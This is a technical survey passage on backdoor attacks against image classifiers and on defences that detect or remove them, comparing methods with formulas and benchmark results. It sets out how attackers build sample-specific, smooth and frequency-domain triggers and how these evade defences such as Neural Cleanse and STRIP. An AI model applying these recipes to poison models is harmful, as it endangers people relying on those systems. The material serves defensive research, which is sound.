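WaNet applies one warping field to every picture. In the Input-aware attack, a second neural network generates a new patch-like pattern for each picture, and the classifier learns to respond to a pattern only on the picture it was made for. A defender who searches for one shared trigger is therefore looking for something the attacker never used. In most published tests, defenders can still remove the backdoor, often with methods that do not reconstruct a trigger.

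### How the attacker trains the generator

Nguyen and Tran call the second network the generator, g. It takes a picture x and produces a trigger g(x), which consists of a mask m and a pattern p. The attacker inserts the trigger with the same formula as before, x · (1 − m) + p · m. In practice there are two generators. The attacker first trains the one that produces masks and freezes it, then trains the one that produces patterns together with the classifier.

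For each training picture x with true class y, the attacker picks another picture x′ at random. The classifier's loss then takes one of these forms, where c is the target class:

- with probability 10%, ℓ(f(x with g(x)), c), so the picture carries its own trigger and the target label;
- with probability 10%, ℓ(f(x with g(x′)), y), so it carries the other picture's trigger and keeps its true label;
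- with probability 80%, ℓ(f(x), y), the ordinary loss on a clean picture.

Training on mismatched triggers makes each pattern work only on the picture it was made for. Nguyen and Tran check this with a cross-trigger test, which measures how often the classifier correctly labels a picture that carries another picture's trigger.

The generator also needs a reason to draw different patterns, and the diversity loss supplies it:

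L_div = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖.

If two pictures are 10 units apart and their triggers are 5 units apart, the diversity loss is 2. If the triggers are almost identical, at a distance of 0.1, the loss is 100. The attacker trains both networks on the equally weighted sum of the classification loss and the diversity loss.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy with another picture's trigger |
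|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

These figures come from test pictures, so the classifier recognises patterns it never saw in training. The attacker can make the patterns less reusable by training on more mismatched pairs. When Nguyen and Tran raised the share of such pairs from 2.5% to 50%, cross-trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 80% to 93%.

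The attack needs both the diversity loss and the mismatched pairs. When only the diversity loss was removed, the generator produced the same pattern for every picture. The classifier then had to give the same triggered picture both the target label and the true label, and its accuracy stayed at 10%. When only the mismatched pairs were removed, training succeeded, but any picture's trigger worked on nearly every other picture. With both removed, the attack behaved like BadNets.

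To use the backdoor, the attacker has to run the generators on each new picture, which takes about three milliseconds, and then alter the image file. The pattern on a sticker printed in advance would not match the picture the camera takes.

### Why a search for one shared pattern has no correct answer

Neural Cleanse can succeed against BadNets by finding the attacker's patch. In an input-aware attack, even a defender who obtained one of the attacker's triggers would learn little from it. If the defender pasted that trigger onto 100 other CIFAR-10 pictures, the model would still classify about 88 of them correctly.

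Nguyen and Tran found that their models passed the Neural Cleanse test on all three datasets. The models passed because they were trained with mismatched pairs. The CIFAR-10 model trained without them had an anomaly index of 9.43, far above the threshold of 2. Because each trigger works only on the picture it matches, the attack also defeats STRIP, a defence that blends a suspicious input with other pictures and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Blending changes the content, so the trigger no longer matches it and the prediction varies as it would for a clean picture.

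This protection covers only patterns that the generator would produce. Training with mismatched pairs teaches the classifier to ignore those patterns on the wrong pictures, but some other patterns may still activate the backdoor on most pictures. A search could then flag the right class by finding a pattern that looks nothing like the attacker's triggers.

### One perturbation for all pictures: i-BAU

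Adversarial unlearning trains the model to resist harmful changes to its input, so it does not need the exact trigger. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the maximum over δ of H(δ, θ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ C,

where H(δ, θ) is the average of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) over the defender's clean pictures. The search finds the change δ that does the most damage, and training adjusts the weights θ until even that change does little. Every picture gets the same δ. The defender does not need to know the target class, because the search only tries to make the correct label unlikely.

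The obvious procedure is to find δ, hold it fixed while updating the weights, and start again. Zeng and colleagues ran a version of this 20 times, and the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically. One reason is that the search usually stops before it reaches the true maximum. Their method, i-BAU, therefore takes into account how δ would shift as the weights change. It updates the weights with

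∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ ∂H/∂δ, where dδ/dθ = −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ ∂²H/∂δ∂θ.

The term ∂H/∂θ is the ordinary gradient for a fixed δ, and the product after it is the correction. If the search had reached a maximum inside the size limit, ∂H/∂δ would be zero and the correction would vanish. Dunnett and colleagues doubt that the correction is reliable when clean data is scarce. It depends on estimated second derivatives, and the research that found such estimates robust to error assumed a large training set.

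The formula adds the same δ to every picture, but an Input-aware trigger is different for each one. Zeng and colleagues still tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 model. The attack success rate fell from 99.20% to 9.58%, and clean accuracy fell from 87.28% to 86.46%.

The remaining 9.58% may not come from the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues treat 10% as the chance level for ten classes. That would make sense if they counted real airplanes as successes, because a tenth of the test pictures are airplanes and even a clean model would score about 10%.

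### One perturbation for each picture: SAU and Neural Polarizer

If the trigger changes with the picture, the search for it can too. Ordinary adversarial training already finds a separate harmful change for each picture, but many of these changes have nothing to do with the backdoor, and learning to resist them all lowers accuracy. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the original backdoored model to narrow the search.

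Suppose a small change to a picture of a cat makes the partly repaired model classify it as an airplane. If the original model makes the same mistake, the change may work the way the trigger does. If the original model instead classifies the changed picture as a cat or a frog, the change is probably not a trigger, since the real trigger makes that model classify nearly every picture as an airplane. SAU therefore looks for changes that make both models predict the same wrong class.

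For each picture, it searches for the change ε that maximises

0.005 · [ℓ(f(x + ε; θ), y) + ℓ(f(x + ε; θ₀), y)] − JS, with no pixel value changing by more than 0.2.

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ for the current ones, and JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far the two models' predictions differ. The defender then adjusts θ to minimise the average of

ℓ(f(x; θ), y) − log(1 − p_ỹ(x + ε; θ)),

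where ỹ is the original model's answer for the changed picture and p_ỹ is the probability that the current model gives to that answer. The second term applies only when ỹ is wrong. It pushes the model away from the wrong class without telling it the right one, so the model can satisfy it with a different mistake.

Narrowing the search improved results substantially on Tiny ImageNet. The Blended attack still succeeded 38.0% of the time after ordinary adversarial training, with clean accuracy at 46.4%, compared with 0.02% and 51.5% after SAU. Wei and colleagues did not include Input-aware models in this comparison.

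*Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) keeps all the original weights fixed and inserts one extra layer near the end of the network. At each position in the feature map, this layer replaces every channel with a weighted mixture of all the channels. It initially passes the features through unchanged, then learns during training to filter out those that the trigger produces.

For each clean picture, the method (NPD) takes the most probable wrong class y′ as a guess at the target. It then finds the change δ, of length at most 3 on CIFAR-10, that pushes the picture most strongly towards y′. The new layer learns by minimising the average of

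ℓ(f(x), y) − 0.4 · log(1 − s_y′) − 0.4 · [log s_y + log(1 − s_max)],

where s_y′, s_y and s_max are the probabilities of the guessed target, the true class and the likeliest wrong class for the changed picture. Unlike SAU, this objective rewards the correct answer on changed pictures.

Dunnett and colleagues object that nobody checked how often the runner-up class is the real target. Guessing the target does seem to worsen the results. When Zhu and colleagues gave the method the true target class, clean accuracy on an Input-aware model was 93.2% instead of 89.6%, and the attack success rate fell from 0.11% to zero.

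*Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) adds class information to the filter. The repaired system first classifies each picture with the original model, then uses the predicted class to guide the filtering. For a triggered picture, the predicted class is normally the target class, so the backdoor itself provides information that has to be estimated in NPD.

Experiments with PBE, a related method, gave some support to the assumption behind adversarial unlearning. Changes that misled a backdoored model tended to push pictures into its target class, whereas a clean model's errors were spread evenly. But Dunnett and colleagues point out that the share of pictures reaching the target class never exceeded 61%.

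### How the size limit favours some triggers

Without a limit on the size of the change, the search could turn a cat into a real airplane, and training the model to call the result a cat would be harmful. How the defender measures size determines which triggers the search can find. The L∞ norm, which SAU uses, is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm, which i-BAU and NPD use, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

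A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 values, one for each pixel in each of three colours. The table shows three hypothetical triggers applied to an evenly grey picture, with a brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares each trigger with the limits in the original experiments.

| Trigger | Change | L∞ | L2 | Within SAU's limit (L∞ ≤ 0.2)? | Within NPD's limit (L2 ≤ 3)? | Within i-BAU's limit (L2 ≤ 10)? |
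|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 white square | 27 values by 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Black-and-white overlay at a ratio of 0.2 | 3,072 values by 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Generated pattern on 40 pixels | 120 values by 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | No | No | Yes |

An L∞ limit suits faint triggers that cover the whole picture, while a tight L2 limit suits strong triggers on a few pixels. SAU's theoretical guarantee depends on the triggered pictures lying within the chosen limit. If they do, a model that classifies every picture within the limit correctly also classifies the triggered ones correctly.

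In experiments, how well a trigger fits the defense matters less than the guarantee suggests. On CIFAR-10, SAU cut the attack success rate of BadNets to 1.5%, even though an opaque patch usually exceeds SAU's limit, and NPD cut that of Blended to 0.4%. A search may only need to find a weaker change that activates some of the same channels as the full trigger.

SAU failed against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the size limit, because the warp's largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.348 there, compared with 0.172 on CIFAR-10, where SAU succeeded. The limit cannot be the whole explanation, because a white patch on a dark background causes an even larger change, yet SAU cut BadNets' success rate to 0.5% on the same dataset.

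For i-BAU, the defender can choose a generous limit. Zeng and colleagues tried several limits against a watermark trigger with an L2 norm of 8.7 on traffic signs. Limits above 8.7 worked well, and removing the limit reduced clean accuracy only slightly, as long as brightness stayed in its valid range. A generous limit may be safe here because no single δ can turn every picture into a convincing example of another class. A search that finds a separate δ for each picture can come much closer to doing so, and probably needs a tighter limit.

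### Does a separate search for each picture work better?

Since Input-aware triggers differ from picture to picture, SAU and NPD should have an advantage over i-BAU. Overlapping groups of researchers tested this in two comparisons, with a 10% poisoning rate and clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The table gives attack success rates, with recovery accuracy in brackets where the researchers measured it.

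| Test | No defence | i-BAU | Separate search for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 98.26% (1.66%) | 63.36% (32.70%) | SAU: 1.27% (88.54%) |
| Wei and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 98.85% (1.06%) | 56.12% (24.86%) | SAU: 0.33% (42.29%) |
| Wei and colleagues, CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 94.59% (4.79%) | 26.22% (42.51%) | SAU: 12.49% (46.19%) |
| Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 98.35% | 0.02% | NPD: 0.11% |
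| Zhu and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 99.19% | 0.46% | NPD: 5.93% |

The first comparison supports the expectation and the second contradicts it. On the same dataset and type of network, i-BAU left an attack success rate of 63% in one study and almost zero in the other. A difference in repair strength might explain the CIFAR-10 results, since i-BAU lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points in the SAU study but by 4.1 points in the NPD study. On Tiny ImageNet, however, i-BAU lowered accuracy more in the study where it failed to remove the backdoor. The attacked models also differed between the studies, and the SAU study's model had lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

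i-BAU differs from SAU and NPD in what it trains and how, as well as in its search, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the search. Zhu and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with two versions of NPD, both given the target class. One searched for a single change shared by all pictures, and the other for a separate change for each picture. On Input-aware models, the shared search reduced the attack success rate to 0.14% on CIFAR-10 and 0.27% on Tiny ImageNet, and the separate search reduced it to 0.00% and 0.04%. Both therefore removed the backdoor, but the separate search preserved more clean accuracy, by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 points on Tiny ImageNet.

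Knowing the target class may matter more than searching separately for each picture. Zhu and colleagues also tested versions of NPD without a target class, though not on Input-aware models. Against SSBA, whose trigger also varies between pictures, the shared search left an attack success rate of 52.4% without a target and 2.5% with the true one. The separate search left 14.2% and 0.8%, respectively.

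Results from the method that Iwahana and colleagues proposed in 2025 also suggest that a separate search is unnecessary. A single feature shift for all pictures cut Input-aware's success rate to at most 1.7% on CIFAR-10, though the comparison did not measure recovery. The attacker's patterns differ in their pixels but must all lead the network to the same answer, so their effects may be similar in the last layers, as FeatureRE's designers found for the warp.

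There is also a theoretical argument for the shared search. Zeng and colleagues derived a limit on how much worse a repaired model can do on new pictures than on the defender's clean ones. For linear models, the corresponding limit for a separate search has an extra factor of √d in one term, where d is the number of values in a picture. That factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10, so resistance to a shared change, learned from a small clean set, should carry over more easily to new pictures.

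In practice, NPD preserved accuracy better than i-BAU when clean data was scarce. Zhu and colleagues found that with only 50 clean pictures, i-BAU lowered the clean accuracy of a BadNets model from 91.8% to 64.6%, while NPD lowered it to 86.9%. NPD's advantage probably comes more from training only one layer than from the type of search it uses.

### Easier to remove than to reconstruct

Nguyen and Tran concluded that their attack could withstand repair as well as detection. As with WaNet, pruning alone did not lower attack success without also lowering clean accuracy. They also tested mode connectivity, which trains a path of models between two backdoored ones and picks a model along it. The error rates on clean and triggered pictures never differed by more than about 20 percentage points, so no model on the path was both accurate and free of the backdoor.

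Later repair methods worked much better. The next table gives Wei and colleagues' results for other methods on ResNet-18 models with an Input-aware backdoor. EP prunes neurons whose activations have an unusual distribution.

| Method | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | Attack success | Recovery | DER | Tiny ImageNet: clean accuracy | Attack success | Recovery | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
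| Fine-Pruning | 91.74% | 0.04% | 44.54% | 0.991 | 55.28% | 62.92% | 24.70% | 0.669 |
| ANP | 91.04% | 1.32% | 86.71% | 0.985 | 35.39% | 0.00% | 11.82% | 0.884 |
| EP | 89.86% | 2.23% | 85.20% | 0.976 | 57.23% | 0.24% | 24.74% | 0.992 |
| NAD | 93.18% | 1.68% | 91.12% | 0.983 | 47.91% | 1.86% | 43.13% | 0.937 |
| Neural Cleanse | 92.61% | 0.76% | 90.87% | 0.988 | 56.20% | 0.09% | 52.19% | 0.988 |

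All five methods cut attack success below 3% on CIFAR-10, and four did so on Tiny ImageNet. NAD does not search for a trigger, yet it restored more triggered CIFAR-10 pictures to their true class than SAU did.

The methods rank differently by recovery accuracy than by DER. Fine-Pruning had the highest DER on CIFAR-10, but the repaired model still misclassified more than half of the triggered pictures, nearly all of them into classes other than the target. EP had the highest DER on Tiny ImageNet but recovered only 25% of triggered pictures, less than half as many as Neural Cleanse. The triggers do not hide enough of the picture to explain these low recovery rates, because other methods recovered far more pictures with the same triggers in place. This kind of damage can also affect some classes more than others.

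Neural Cleanse's success is surprising, since the attack's main purpose was to defeat searches like this one. Neural Cleanse returns a model unchanged if it flags no class, so here it must have found a suspicious pattern. That fits the gap in the attacker's training, which does not rule out a pattern that works across pictures but that the generator would never produce.

However, Neural Cleanse does not detect this attack consistently, so neither defenders nor attackers can rely on the outcome. On the VGG19 model, it left the attack success rate at 94.6%. In Zhu and colleagues' NPD experiments, it cut the rate from 98.35% to 10.48%, but it had no effect in the FT-SAM study, which came from an overlapping group and reported the same starting rate.

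VGG19 was also the network on which the backdoor was hardest to remove. Fine-Pruning left an attack success rate of 86.8%, NAD left 23.4%, and SAU, the best defense, still left 12.5%. But the backdoored model had a clean accuracy of only 77.7%, while the BadNets and Blended models on the same network reached about 90%, so a buyer might well reject it before looking for a backdoor. The poisoning rate mattered less, at least for NPD on ResNet-18, where attack success stayed at 3.5% or below for every rate from 5% to 40%.

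The backdoor is usually easy to remove, perhaps because the trigger is tied to the picture's content. The network has to process both the pattern and the picture to determine whether they match. Nguyen and Tran mapped the regions that influenced the prediction and found them spread across the image, whereas with older attacks they were concentrated on the trigger. The backdoor may therefore share channels with ordinary recognition, as WaNet's backdoor may, in which case training on clean pictures would disturb it.

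However, the D3 experiments showed that ordinary fine-tuning does not always remove the backdoor. The backdoor is also robust to changes in the input. Blurring the pictures lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.7% to 69.3%, but the attack still succeeded 99.6% of the time.

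## Frequency-based and other invisible triggers

People can usually see the trigger in an input-aware attack. Other attackers have tried to hide the trigger from people or from image-analysis software, using smooth patterns, faint waves, hidden strings and slightly coarser colours. Some of these backdoors survive fine-tuning almost intact, but a trigger that is hard to see does not consistently make a backdoor harder to remove.

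### Pictures as sums of waves

A computer normally stores a picture as a grid of brightness values. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, describes the same picture as a sum of wave patterns. For one colour channel with N × N pixels, the strength of each wave is

D(k, l) = w(k) w(l) Σ g(x, y) cos[π(x + ½)k/N] cos[π(y + ½)l/N],

where g(x, y) is the brightness at a pixel, the sum runs over all pixels and w is a scaling factor. Low values of k and l describe gradual changes, such as a sky that fades towards the horizon. High values describe sharp edges and fine texture. The transform loses no information, so its inverse restores the picture.

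Low frequencies dominate ordinary photographs because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) compared the average spectrum of clean pictures with that of pictures carrying the triggers then in use, including BadNets and Blended, and found that every trigger added strong high frequencies. A patch adds them through its sharp edges. Blended overlays an unrelated image, whose edges and texture can add variation between neighbouring pixels where the original picture was smooth.

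### Detecting triggered pictures

These traces make triggered pictures easy to detect. Zeng and colleagues trained a detector on the spectra of clean pictures and of pictures they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and overlays. The detector never saw the attackers' triggers, yet it caught 98.5% of triggered pictures on average. On CIFAR-10 it caught 90.5% of BadNets pictures, while a similar detector that worked on pixels caught 1.4%. The published accuracies imply that the spectral detector also wrongly flagged about 2% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 12% of clean traffic signs.

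*Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) takes another approach to protecting the input, with two defences that alter the spectrum of each picture before the model classifies it. Both kinds of defence leave the model's weights unchanged, so the backdoor works again as soon as someone uses the model without the filter. A high detection rate therefore does not show that a defender could remove the backdoor.

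### LF: a smooth trigger

Zeng and colleagues then designed a trigger without high frequencies, which benchmarks call LF. Simply blurring random patches and photographs worked badly, with an average attack success rate of 75.5% and clean accuracy of 76.3%. They therefore searched for a smooth pattern that a network would learn easily:

1. The attacker takes a classifier trained on clean data and starts with an empty pattern r.
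2. For each picture that the classifier does not yet assign to the target class, the attacker computes the small change that would push it towards that class.
3. A low-pass filter removes the high frequencies from this change, and the attacker adds the rest to r.
4. After each pass over the pictures, the attacker makes the most common wrong answer the new target class. The search ends when r misleads the classifier often enough.

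The attacker then adds r to the training pictures in the usual way. With a poisoning rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 97.3% and clean accuracy was 84.5%, one point below a clean model's. Attack success reached about 95% within one pass over the data, when accuracy on the training pictures was still below 30%.

The LF trigger covers the whole image, which violates Neural Cleanse's assumption of a small mask. It fits the assumption of adversarial unlearning much better. Apart from a rescaling of brightness, every triggered image has the form x + r, and i-BAU searches for a change r shared by all images. The pattern also misleads a clean classifier to some extent, so it probably acts on features that the network needs for ordinary recognition. That would make the backdoor hard to remove by pruning channels that are inactive on clean images.

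The smooth pattern also evaded detection at first. Meta Neural Analysis, a method for distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones, did worse than chance on LF models until Zeng and colleagues included smooth triggers in its design. After the frequency detector was similarly retrained with smooth triggers, it detected LF with 82.5% accuracy and limited attack success to 19.7%.

### SIG and FTrojan: choosing the frequency directly

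SIG adds a wave of brightness to the picture, which appears as faint vertical stripes:

x̂(i, j) = x(i, j) + Δ sin(2πjf/m),

where j is the column, m the number of columns, Δ the strength and f the number of waves across the picture. Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, which accompanied the 2022 benchmark, set Δ = 40 on a scale of 0 to 255 and f = 6. SIG is a clean-label attack. In the running example, the attacker adds stripes only to real airplanes and leaves their labels correct. The network learns to associate the stripes with "airplane", and later classifies a striped cat as one.

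A rough calculation shows why Neural Cleanse may miss SIG. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mask with a white or black pattern needs a value of 2c to brighten or darken a mid-grey pixel by c. SIG's stripes change a pixel by about 0.1 on average, so the mask's values add up to about 200 on a 32×32 picture, almost the same as for a Blended overlay at a ratio of 0.2.

In FTrojan, the attacker transforms the image into frequency components, changes the strength of a few of them and transforms it back. The 2024 edition of BackdoorBench, by Wu and colleagues, lists FTrojan as invisible, global and non-additive, with the same trigger for every image. The label "non-additive" is debatable. If the attacker adds a fixed amount to a frequency component, this is the same, apart from rounding, as adding a fixed pattern to the pixels, which is what SIG does.

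Related attacks differ in which frequency components they change and how. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) sets a target intensity for each selected frequency. If the attacker replaces the original intensity with this target, the size of the change depends on the picture, so the trigger is not a fixed pattern. *Check Your Other Door!* selects the frequencies the model is most sensitive to. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) notes that careless choices leave visible traces in the spectrum, and penalises large changes. A single penalty covers both pixels and frequencies because the distance between the clean and triggered pictures is the same in both.

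This equality also lets us compare a frequency trigger with the size limits used in adversarial unlearning. Suppose an attacker adds 1 to one frequency component in each of the three colour channels of a CIFAR-10 picture, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The total change has an L2 norm of √3 ≈ 1.7, and no pixel value changes by more than about 0.06. This is within the limits of SAU, NPD and i-BAU, so adversarial unlearning should in principle work against FTrojan, provided the search finds the right pattern among the many that fit within the limit.

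### SSBA: a string hidden by an encoder

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) argued that defences had succeeded mainly because every triggered picture carried the same trigger. The paper's attack, SSBA, borrows a technique for hiding messages in photographs. The attacker trains an encoder to hide a short string in a picture while changing its appearance as little as possible, together with a decoder that learns to read the string back. The attacker then passes some training pictures through the encoder, always with the same string, and gives them the target label.

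SSBA hides the same string in every poisoned image, but the pixel changes that carry it differ between images. Unlike the Input-aware attack, SSBA requires no control over the classifier's training. Poisoning 2% of the data was enough for an attack success rate above 95% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. An encoder trained on faces also worked for attacks on ImageNet, so the attacker does not need to train a new one for each dataset.

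Trigger inversion assumes that one pattern works on every picture, and SSBA is designed to violate that assumption. Li and colleagues also expected SSBA to resist pruning, since a network might need more than a few separate neurons to recognise such a complicated trigger. When they pruned 20% of the neurons, SSBA's success rate stayed above 95%, while those of BadNets and Blended fell sharply. But their "Blended" trigger was a 20×20 square in the corner at 10% opacity, so the comparison does not show that SSBA is harder to prune than an overlay on the whole picture.

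The triggers are also not entirely sample-specific. Li and colleagues took the change that the encoder had made to one image and added it to another. This activated the backdoor 23.3% of the time on ImageNet and 98.1% of the time on a set of celebrity faces. They suggest that faces are similar enough for their triggers to be interchangeable. Wu and colleagues found that many other strings of the same length could also activate an SSBA backdoor. The network may have learned to recognise traces of the encoder in general, which would give defenders a common pattern to find.

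### BppAttack: fewer colour levels

Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, exploit the fact that people hardly notice small reductions in colour depth. They replace each brightness value x, from 0 to 255, with

T(x) = 255 · round(x(2^d − 1)/255) / (2^d − 1).

With the usual setting of d = 5, each channel has 32 levels instead of 256. The levels are about 8 apart, so rounding alone changes a value by at most about 4. For example, 100 becomes 99. The attacker then applies dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error to its neighbours to prevent visible bands in smooth areas.

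A network has difficulty learning such a small change through ordinary training, so the attacker has to control the training. The attacker searches for other small changes that push clean pictures into the target class and trains the network not to treat them as the trigger. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor without this step, but with it the anomaly index fell below the detection threshold.

The same step could weaken adversarial unlearning, because the attacker has already trained the model against the kind of change the defender would look for. Wang and colleagues did not test an adversarial-unlearning method. They did test pruning, and attack success stayed close to or above clean accuracy on three of four datasets. As with the original WaNet tests, their account covers only the pruning stage of Fine-Pruning, not the fine-tuning that should follow.

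Dunnett and colleagues included BppAttack in their comparison of 16 removal methods. BNP, which prunes neurons with unusual activation statistics, worked well against BppAttack, but against Blended it was the weakest of the leading methods. FT-SAM and SAU were fairly consistent across attacks, with some exceptions that did not include BppAttack. How the attacker trains the model also affects the traces the backdoor leaves inside the network, which must be measured separately.

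### Removal results under one protocol

Wu and colleagues tested LF, SIG and SSBA alongside the older attacks, using the same settings for each removal method across all attacks. They did not test FTrojan or BppAttack. The tables give their results for a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10, where the defender has 2,500 clean pictures. Each cell gives the attack success rate, with recovery accuracy in brackets. The poisoning rate in the first table is 10%.

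| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | NAD | Neural Cleanse | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LF | 99.3% (0.7%) | 78.4% (19.4%) | 99.0% (1.0%) | 47.8% (47.5%) | 1.4% (87.5%) | 0.6% (82.7%) |
| Blended | 99.9% (0.1%) | 96.1% (3.6%) | 99.3% (0.7%) | 97.7% (2.1%) | 99.9% (0.1%) | 2.2% (61.2%) |
| SIG | 98.3% (1.7%) | 2.4% (69.7%) | 26.2% (20.6%) | 10.7% (64.2%) | 98.3% (1.7%) | 0.0% (48.8%) |
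| SSBA | 97.9% (2.0%) | 74.8% (23.3%) | 83.5% (15.4%) | 77.4% (20.9%) | 0.6% (87.0%) | 0.4% (79.9%) |
| Input-aware | 98.3% (1.7%) | 1.7% (90.5%) | 0.0% (44.5%) | 1.7% (91.1%) | 0.8% (90.9%) | 1.6% (87.0%) |

In the next table, the poisoning rate is 5%.

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | NAD | Neural Cleanse | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LF | 98.0% (1.9%) | 93.6% (6.0%) | 98.4% (1.5%) | 94.2% (5.3%) | 98.0% (1.9%) | 2.7% (82.8%) |
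| Blended | 99.6% (0.4%) | 98.8% (1.2%) | 98.9% (1.1%) | 99.1% (0.9%) | 99.6% (0.4%) | 12.0% (58.5%) |
| SIG | 97.1% (2.9%) | 96.4% (3.5%) | 99.8% (0.2%) | 97.0% (2.9%) | 97.1% (2.9%) | 0.2% (49.6%) |
| SSBA | 94.9% (4.8%) | 87.5% (11.7%) | 87.1% (12.1%) | 88.6% (10.6%) | 0.8% (87.9%) | 0.7% (81.6%) |
| Input-aware | 90.2% (8.9%) | 89.3% (10.0%) | 52.7% (44.5%) | 97.1% (2.7%) | 90.2% (8.9%) | 2.2% (86.4%) |

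Many of the 10% figures for Blended and Input-aware exactly match those in the later studies by Wei and colleagues. The research groups overlap and probably reused the same runs, so the agreement does not independently confirm the results.

ANP was the only method that worked against all five triggers at both rates, but it usually lowered clean accuracy by six to eight points. Neural Cleanse either removed a backdoor almost completely or left the model unchanged. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments with five random seeds, Neural Cleanse's detection step produced different results for the same attack, so any one of its successes or failures in these tables may be due to chance.

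SIG seems easy to remove by fine-tuning at a poisoning rate of 10% and almost impossible to remove at 5%, probably because of its clean-label design. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 airplanes, so at 10% all of them have stripes and the network is never trained on a clean one. If it misclassified every clean airplane and did as well as usual on the other nine classes, its clean accuracy would be about 84%, close to the actual 84.5%. Clean accuracy rose to 90.8% after fine-tuning, which had to teach the network a whole class and so changed the weights a great deal. At 5%, half of the airplanes are clean, so the network already fits the defender's images well and fine-tuning does almost nothing.

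Recovery from SIG was poor even where attack success was low. After ANP, fewer than half of the striped pictures were classified correctly. Wu and colleagues also tested stripe frequencies from one to five waves per picture. As the frequency rose, the attack success rate after removal with ANP's standard setting fell from 5.8% to 2.0%, but recovery accuracy also fell, from 85.1% to 58.3%. They concluded that higher frequencies are harder to defend against, but these results support this only for recovery. Without the same test on a clean model, it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the stripes hiding the object.

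### LF and Blended: similar against fine-tuning

LF and Blended both add one fixed pattern to the whole picture, and Fine-Pruning had almost no effect on either. At a poisoning rate of 5%, fine-tuning and NAD also failed against both attacks. At 10%, LF was clearly less resistant than Blended, especially to NAD, which halved LF's success rate but had almost no effect on Blended's. On a VGG-19 network at the same poisoning rate, LF's success rate after fine-tuning was 62.8%, compared with 94.4% for Blended.

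The two differ more in recovery. After ANP, the model classified pictures with the LF trigger almost as well as clean ones, but recovery accuracy for Blended was about 25 points below clean accuracy at the 10% rate. The overlay hides some of the picture, which probably explains only part of this gap, because Neural Cleanse removed the Blended backdoor on VGG-19 and left recovery accuracy only 12 points below clean accuracy. ANP probably left some of the overlay's effect in place or damaged channels that the model needs to classify pictures that contain it.

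LF's survival also casts doubt on the idea that fine-tuning removes WaNet because its backdoor shares features with ordinary recognition. If that were the reason, LF should be among the easiest backdoors to remove. The shape of the loss may matter more. Wu and colleagues measured how sharply the loss on triggered pictures curves around the trained weights, and found it flatter than the loss on clean pictures for LF and SIG. By the calculation given for D3, a defender has to move the weights further before such a backdoor weakens. The loss curved sharply for WaNet and Input-aware, which fits their removal at the same 10% poisoning rate, but it also curved sharply for SSBA, which fine-tuning did not remove.

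### SSBA and Input-aware: the order depends on the poisoning rate

SSBA and Input-aware both change the pixels differently in each image. At a poisoning rate of 10%, however, fine-tuning left SSBA with an attack success rate of 74.8% and Input-aware with 1.7%. At 5% poisoning, both were still at almost 90%. On VGG-19, SSBA had the higher success rate after fine-tuning at 10% poisoning (46.3%, against 13.4% for Input-aware), but Input-aware had the higher one at 5% (67.7%, against 28.2% for SSBA).

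The Neural Cleanse results are even more unexpected given SSBA's design, under which no single pattern should work on all pictures. Neural Cleanse cut SSBA's success rate to below 1% at both poisoning rates and restored about 87% of triggered pictures to their true class. This is probably because triggers on faces are interchangeable and many strings activate the backdoor. Unlike the Input-aware attacker, SSBA's attacker never trains the network to reject a trigger made for another picture, so the network may not learn to treat triggers as input-specific even though their pixels are.

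Grouping attacks by this label can also mislead in the other direction. Dunnett and colleagues found that most methods handled input-specific attacks better than fixed ones. But of the eight attacks they tested, Blended and SSBA, which is input-specific, were the hardest to remove, and SSBA was an exception even for FT-SAM and SAU. In the other three input-specific attacks, Input-aware, WaNet and BppAttack, the attacker controls the training.

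### Does invisibility make a backdoor harder to remove?

Wang and colleagues repeated Nguyen and Tran's test of how well people can spot triggered traffic signs. The next table compares their error rates with the CIFAR-10 results of Wu and colleagues. Guessing would give a 50% error rate.

| Trigger | Pictures judged wrongly by people | Attack success after fine-tuning, 10% poisoning | Attack success after fine-tuning, 5% poisoning |
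|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 2.2% | 2.4% | 96.4% |
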